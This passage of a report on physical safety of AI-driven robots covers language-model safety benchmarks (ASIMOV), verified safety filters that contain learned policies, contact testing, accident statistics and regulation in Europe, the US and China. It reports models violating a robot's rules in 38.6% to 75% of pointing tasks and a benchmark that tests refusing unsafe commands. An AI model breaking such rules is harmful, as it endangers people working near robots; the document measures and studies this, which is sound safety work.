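Amending one constitution raised its agreement with human judgements from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best generated constitution reached 84.3 per cent, so the model and the human raters still disagreed on about one judgement in six. Some of the rules are also too vague to control a movement. For example, the rule "pass objects to humans safely and respectfully" doesn't specify which end of a pair of scissors should come first. Sermanet and colleagues say that their constitutions are for research and not for uses that need safety guarantees.

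### What the ASIMOV benchmarks show

Sermanet and colleagues' questions formed the first version of ASIMOV, Google DeepMind's series of robot safety tests. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) introduced a second version with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images with a rule about the robot's own limits. They based many of the scenarios on injury reports from American hospitals.

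| Task | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct (average of three leading models) |
| Judge how a proposed action changes the danger | 74% correct (top models) |
| Judge how severe an injury could be after the action | 66% correct (top models) |
| Point only to objects that the robot's rules allow | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models scored lower as the task got closer to acting. They also scored lower on video than on text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse than large ones. Training helped considerably. A Google model trained on only 200 examples of the pointing task broke fewer rules than any of the others.

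Newer models are much better. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's task and passes each step to a VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), an article on a software vendor's blog, lists the scores from Google's own chart.

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
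| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

The previous robotics model, only a few months older, did worse than the general-purpose models on both tests. A company that chose it because it was made for robots would have had the least safe of the four models.

Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark closer to a robot's actual work. According to Parada, it tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. The launch announcement gives no scores for it. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

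### From judging a scene to moving in it

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) argues that a model's decision can make sense in words but does not reliably predict a safe physical result, because safety also depends on geometry and motion. For example, a model may correctly plan to hand over scissors handle first, but the blades may sweep past the worker's face while the robot's wrist turns.

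Google's results give a rough estimate of how much performance is lost when a VLA turns a plan into movement. Utomo reports that ER 2 scored 74.0 per cent when a human operator carried out its instructions by remote control, and 60.0 per cent when a VLA did. The planner was the same, so the difference comes from the execution. These tests measured whether the robot completed its task, not whether it was safe, but execution errors can also be unsafe, for example if the robot drops a cup.

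Timing is another obstacle. In Jindal and colleagues' video test, the models had to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 0.75 seconds of the correct moment on average, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in that time. The streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image per second, according to Utomo. Someone who is 1.5 metres away in one image could therefore reach the robot before the next one.

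Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. This ability is useful as an extra precaution, but Google does not offer it as a protective device. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same ability in an earlier model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The terms in the model's published description, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbid using the model in safety-critical work such as healthcare.

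### Can a small verified layer contain any policy?

On one view, familiar from the Simplex architecture, a small, verified program can keep a learned policy's actions safe even if nobody understands the policy. Thumm and Althoff's proof makes no assumptions about the policy, so it would hold even if the policy chose its targets at random, and it would still hold after any update to θ. The safety layer is also small enough to examine in full, which nobody can do with a VLA. On this view, a robot's safety should never depend on its judgement, although better judgement makes it more useful.

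The opposing view is that such a layer cannot distinguish dangerous contacts from harmless ones. A touch of 0.4 joules from a blunt gripper is within ISO's limit for a hand, even if the hand has a drip needle in it. Römer and colleagues' filter can apply different energy limits to sharp and blunt parts or to different body regions, but it needs another system to recognise them first, for example to identify a fork and a mouth. If that system is a learned network, the verified layer will use its mistaken outputs as if they were correct.

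Each position is partly right. The layer can keep any policy within limits on quantities that someone has specified and the robot can measure, which is much stronger assurance than any language model's benchmark score provides. But it does not protect against hazards that nobody specified, so Kim and colleagues treat semantic safety as a separate category alongside physical safety.

Engineers can combine the two by letting the language model tighten the limits but never loosen them. If the model mistakes a cup of cold water for hot tea, the robot stays unnecessarily far from the child. If the model overlooks the tea, the ordinary limits on force and speed still apply, though they will not prevent a scald. Sermanet and colleagues sketch a similar arrangement, with a separate "safety brain" that checks each instruction before it reaches the robot's body, but have not built it.

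Even a filter that judged every movement correctly could only stop the bad ones. If it blocks a blades-first handover of scissors, the robot is left holding them in front of the worker, and it needs a policy that has learned how to turn them round.

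## Tests, accident records and legal requirements

An assembly bench can injure someone even if its gripper, scanner and safety filter have each passed their own tests, for instance because the filter's map lacks a newly added fixture. Evidence about the whole application has to come from the finished installation, or from many installations like it. Engineers gather this evidence by measuring contacts, simulating unusual behaviour and counting hours of operation, while accident records show where earlier precautions failed.

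### Measuring contact on site

To check a force-limited robot, an installer lets it hit a calibrated device. The device has a force sensor behind a spring that imitates the stiffness of a body part, and a rubber pad in front imitates soft tissue. A pressure-sensitive film shows how the force is distributed. ISO published test methods for these measurements in 2023.

On the assembly bench, the installer would fix the device where the worker's hand rests, choose the spring for a hand and run the real program at full speed, with the real bracket in the gripper. The highest force in the first half-second must stay below 280 newtons, and the force after that below 140. If the device records 160 newtons at first and 150 after half a second, the initial force is acceptable but the sustained force is too high. Slowing the arm may not help, because the motors produce the sustained force. The installer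 has to make the arm yield sooner or push less.

A measuring device bolted to the bench represents a trapped hand, and an arm like the Panda hits it with about three times the force that a free hand would feel. An installer who uses a fixed device to test free contact without correcting for this difference will slow the arm far more than necessary. Measurement error also matters, because if the device reads 136 newtons and can be wrong by 5 per cent, the true force may be as high as 143 newtons.

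Each measurement covers one posture, speed and workpiece. A few measurements are enough for a fixed program with few possible contact points, but a learned policy may bring the gripper down somewhere that was not measured. For a learned policy, the installer can test the fastest movement that the safety layer permits at the worst posture, instead of the movements the policy happens to make.

Force readings also leave out much of what can go wrong, including human behaviour and the rate of equipment failures. *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots*, a study for Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, considered both and examined the draft force limits and the methods for testing them.

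### Searching for situations nobody listed

An installer measures only the contacts that someone thought of. To find others, engineers can simulate the worker as well as the robot, but there are too many possible behaviours to try. If a task has ten steps and the worker could do six different things at each, there are about 60 million sequences. If each sequence takes ten seconds to simulate, one computer would need 19 years to run them all.

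In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) found hazards in an industrial robot cell by using an optimisation algorithm to steer a simulated person towards high-risk behaviour. Their 2021 paper, *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, applied the idea to a worker who shares a task with a robot arm and a mobile robot. They point out that simulating only the expected behaviour can leave critical hazards undiscovered. On the assembly bench, such a search might find that the camera cannot see a worker reaching under the gripper for a dropped screw as the arm descends.

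This kind of search cannot show how likely an accident is, because it is designed to favour dangerous behaviour. If it finds five collisions in 10,000 simulated shifts, the real rate could be far lower than one in 2,000, and if it finds none, it may have missed situations that lead to collisions. Estimating a rate requires a random sample of realistic situations. The review *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) describes work by Weng and colleagues that samples scenarios to characterise the overall safety of legged robots. Even an estimate from a random sample applies to the real robot only as far as the simulated people move like real ones.

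Homes are harder to simulate because each task changes the starting point of the next. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) proposes testing robots in sequences of tasks as well as from a clean start. A robot might pass separate tests of putting down a cup and wiping a table, yet scald someone if it leaves hot tea at the table's edge and then wipes. The paper suggests searching simulations for injuries and for states with few safe ways out, then repeating the worst cases with real robots in a controlled space.

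### Three million hours without a failure

Operating experience is the most direct evidence, but low failure rates take a very long time to confirm. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

To support a claim that the rate is below λ with 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be at most 5 per cent:

T ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

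The limit for performance level d is one dangerous failure per million hours, which makes T about 3 million hours. One robot would have to run day and night for 342 years without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots working 4,000 hours a year each would need seven and a half years. If one dangerous failure occurs, the required total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

Agility Robotics has logged 65,000 hours with its humanoids, which seems small by comparison. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the record would support only the claim that such failures happen less than once in about 22,000 hours.

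The calculation assumes that somebody notices every dangerous failure and that the test hours resemble later use. A scanner's failure to detect people may go unnoticed for weeks if nobody enters the area it monitors. A camera that fails to detect gloved hands can do so only when they are in view, and if they are in view a tenth of the time, the robots need ten times as many test hours.

A software change may restart the count, because the earlier hours were logged on a program that no longer runs. With monthly updates, a company would need about 4,100 robots running non-stop to collect 3 million hours between updates. This is a strong practical reason to keep the safety functions in a separate program that rarely changes. Hours logged on the safety program can still count after the company retrains the policy, provided the new policy does not rely on that program in new ways, such as by approaching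 hands more often.

### What the accident records contain

Most accident studies start with a text search because injury records lack a standard code for robots, as the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) explains in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "cobot", then read each description. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers read 2,399 possible cases and confirmed 1,076. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) uses severe injury reports sent to the American regulator OSHA. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021) compiled accidents from South Korean government records for *Critical Hazard Factors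 in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*.

| Study | Place and period | Cases | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 78% involved contact with a robot moving under its own power; 59% of descriptions mention maintenance |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | US, 2015–2022 | 77 severe accidents | Stationary robots mostly cost people fingers or broke bones in the head and torso; mobile robots mostly broke bones in the legs and feet |
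| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 28% struck by an object, 13% caught or compressed, 21% overexertion, 11% falls and trips |
| Lee and colleagues | South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | 52% caught or crushed, 36% collisions; 43% happened during maintenance |

Maintenance, unexpected starts and clamping recur throughout the accident records. Layne describes an injection-moulding machine that began its automatic cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools, and a driverless forklift that restarted while someone was removing debris from it. In South Korea, 46 per cent of the accidents happened while the robot was in operation, but Lee and colleagues found that these also involved unusual tasks, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. Hands and fingers were injured most often, at 31 per cent, followed by the head and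 face at 24 per cent.

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, most often entering a dangerous area. They trace this behaviour to causes such as haste and fatigue, which is more speculative because an accident report rarely shows what someone was thinking. Classifying an accident as unsafe behaviour can also hide a design fault. For example, if a part jams twenty times a shift and restarting the cell takes five minutes, workers have a strong incentive to reach in while the robot is running.

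### Records on collaborative robots

The claims records in the Ohio study do not show how often force-limited robot arms injure people. The reviewers classified 75.7 per cent of the claims as "collaborative", but that label describes the type of work, such as assembly or welding, not whether the robot's force was limited. The claims go back to 2001, before light, force-limited arms were common, and welders made more claims than any other occupation.

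The number of claims per year fell by 51 per cent over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. This is plausible, but they had no reliable count of employees, so they could not calculate claim rates. A fall in the number of people working near robots would produce the same trend.

OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia on workplace safety, cites a 2024 survey in Europe in which 10 per cent of respondents in industry reported using collaborative robots at work. The figure gives some idea of how many people are exposed, but it comes without a count of injuries for the same group.

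Universal Robots' *Improvements in Robot Application Safety* reports that Germany had 0.00043 accidents per industrial robot in 2020, or about one for every 2,300 robots, counting only accidents that caused at least three days' absence. The rate had been falling by 6 to 7 per cent a year. Universal Robots is a robot manufacturer, but the article uses data from the German accident insurers. The figure covers all industrial robots, including those behind fences, so it doesn't measure the risk to a person who works within a robot's reach for a whole shift.

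All these counts are probably too low. The Ohio data exclude most very large employers, which insure themselves, and some workers do not file claims because they fear retaliation. Layne's search could miss a death if the description used the word "manipulator" instead of "robot".

### Which accidents a limit on motion could have prevented

Limits on force, speed and distance address some of the recurring causes of accidents much better than others, and clamping is the clearest case. A light arm that kept its force below 140 newtons would be unlikely to cut off a finger with a blunt surface, although a sharp tool could still do so. A heavy welding robot cannot work within such a limit, so it needs a fence or reliable separation.

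A specification can prevent unexpected starts if it covers the change from standstill to motion. The driverless forklift should have checked for a person before it moved. Many safety systems monitor the entrance to a robot cell but not the space inside, so they can fail to detect a worker already inside when someone else presses the start button.

The limits may not work during maintenance, because a technician may have removed a cover, disconnected a sensor or switched off the controller that enforces them. The usual protection is lockout: disconnecting the robot from its energy supply and locking the switch so that nobody can turn it on. The technician may also have to support the arm first so that it cannot fall. Layne recommends complete shutdown and lockout for non-routine work on traditional industrial robots.

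The Ohio claims provide a rough estimate of how much motion limits could help. An object or piece of equipment struck the worker in 301 cases and caught or compressed them in 144, which together make up 41 per cent of the claims. The share that motion limits could have prevented is probably smaller, because the object was not always the robot. Most of the remaining claims involved strains, falls, harmful substances or workers bumping into things. In 19 per cent of all claims, the robot was not powered.

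### What surgical robots add

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2000 to 2013, when American surgeons carried out about 1.75 million robotic procedures. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. From 2007 onwards, deaths and injuries together stayed at about 83 per 100,000 procedures.

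Robots did not necessarily cause these 144 deaths. Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed 86 of the death reports and found that half gave the inherent risks of surgery as the cause. Another 12 per cent cited the patient's medical history, 7 per cent cited mistakes by surgeons or staff, and most of the others gave no cause.

The category closest to unsafe motion is "unintended operation of instruments", with 1,078 reports, 52 injuries and 2 deaths. It includes movements that the surgeon did not command, as well as instruments that failed to work or that the system did not recognise. A limit on motion could have prevented only some of these cases. It would have done little to prevent the 1,557 reported cases of broken or burnt pieces falling into patients.

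The reports also show that stopping a robot can disrupt surgery. In 536 cases the robot detected an internal fault or reported an error, and some of these faults put it into a safe state from which it could not recover. Surgeons finished the operation by another method in 62 per cent of the 536 cases and rescheduled it in 25 per cent. Stopping may have been the right response to the fault, but the patient still needed the operation.

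Under-reporting is easier to judge in hospitals than in factories. Hospitals that studied their own robots found malfunctions in about 3 per cent of procedures on average, while the malfunctions reported nationally to the FDA amounted to 0.46 per cent of procedures, less than a sixth of that rate.

Two later studies cover only joint-replacement robots. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 adverse events in reports on hip-replacement robots from 2017 to 2021, of which 56 per cent were hardware failures. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* covers 140 reports on joint-replacement robots from 2012 to 2025, but there was too little information on the number of operations to calculate a trend.

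### Humanoids and a disputed warning

Records for humanoids are scarce. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 events involving people and humanoids into 12 types. The most common were falls onto a person (18 cases), followed by blows from the arm or torso (15). Another 12 events involved crushing or pinching during a handover, and 6 involved stopping or restarting. The list is useful for planning tests, but it can't be used to determine whether a humanoid is more dangerous than a bench-mounted robot arm because it doesn't include operating hours.

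In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in California. Gruendel alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door. Figure disputes the allegations and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance.

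The allegations about strength, even if true, do not establish how likely an injury is. Many industrial arms could fracture a skull, and their safety depends on what keeps them slow or away from people. Estimating the likelihood of injury would require the forces measured in a collision, the failure rate of whatever limits those forces, and how close people are allowed to come.

### European law

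In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. *Collaborative robot systems* (DGUV, 2017), guidance from the German accident insurers, places force-limited installations under the directive. Under the regulation, the manufacturer must assess the risks, meet the safety requirements and declare that the machine complies. A company that combines a robot, a gripper and a fixture into a working installation usually counts as its manufacturer.

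The regulation contains new rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour develops after the sale. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. These rules are close to limiting outcomes, since they restrict where a learned policy may take the robot without prescribing each movement.

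If a system with self-evolving behaviour uses machine learning to perform a safety function, an independent body has to assess it. A learned policy behind a conventional safety filter may not need this assessment, because the filter performs the safety function, but a learned camera system that controls when the robot stops for a person is much more likely to need it. It is debatable whether "self-evolving behaviour" covers a network that was trained before sale and no longer changes.

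Someone who changes a machine or its software in a way the manufacturer did not plan can take on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a hazard that calls for new protective measures.

The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) adds requirements for "high-risk" AI. In the 2024 text, this includes AI used as a safety component in machinery that needs an independent assessment. The AI's provider must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and allow human oversight. The 2024 text applies these duties to AI in products from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A manufacturer therefore has to check which version is in force when it places a robot on the market.

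### American practice

The United States relies more on general duties and voluntary standards. *Friskier robots can be riskier robots*, an article in the safety trade magazine ISHN, quotes OSHA as saying it has no specific standards for the robotics industry. Employers must still keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and general rules on machine guards and lockout apply to robots. OSHA refers employers to a chapter on industrial robots in its technical manual, which it issued in September 2021.

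Suresh and colleagues name two voluntary American standards, R15.06 for industrial robots and R15.08 for mobile ones. Since 2012, R15.06 has followed ISO 10218. A company can therefore use much the same technical evidence in Europe and the United States, but the United States does not require an independent body to approve a factory robot simply because it uses machine learning. Surgical robots, however, need FDA clearance or approval before sale.

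### Chinese standards for humanoids

China has moved fastest on standards specifically for humanoids. Six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with one of the drafters. They cover the general framework, perception, planning, motion control, manipulation and a simulation platform for testing. The article gives the recommended maximum speed for a robot approaching people as 0.5 metres per second, about half an adult's strolling pace.

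That limit gives people more time to react but does not make every collision harmless. If a 50-kilogram humanoid walked into someone's chest at 0.5 metres per second and hit like a single rigid body, the tissue would absorb about 2.8 joules, or 6.3 joules if the person's back was against a wall. ISO's limit for the chest is 1.6 joules. A real humanoid's joints yield, so the impact could be milder. The article describes a walking speed, and a robot that walks slowly can still swing its arm fast.

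Many of the other figures in the interview concern performance. For example, the robot must update its joint and posture data at least 200 times a second and succeed in at least 90 per cent of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm. A robot could meet the grasping requirement and still be unfit to hand people hot tea, because it could fail to grasp one cup in ten.

Mandatory rules are at an earlier stage. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that on 2 December 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced plans for a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoids and eight other mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety. The public consultation, open from 3 to 9 December, is about whether to start drafting these standards, so manufacturers do not yet have binding limits to design for.

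The planned ethics standard would require the user's confirmation before any intimate physical interaction, which would make consent to touch a design requirement. The ministry also plans many standards beyond these nine projects. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes an August draft guideline that aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, on subjects including testing, applications and safety.
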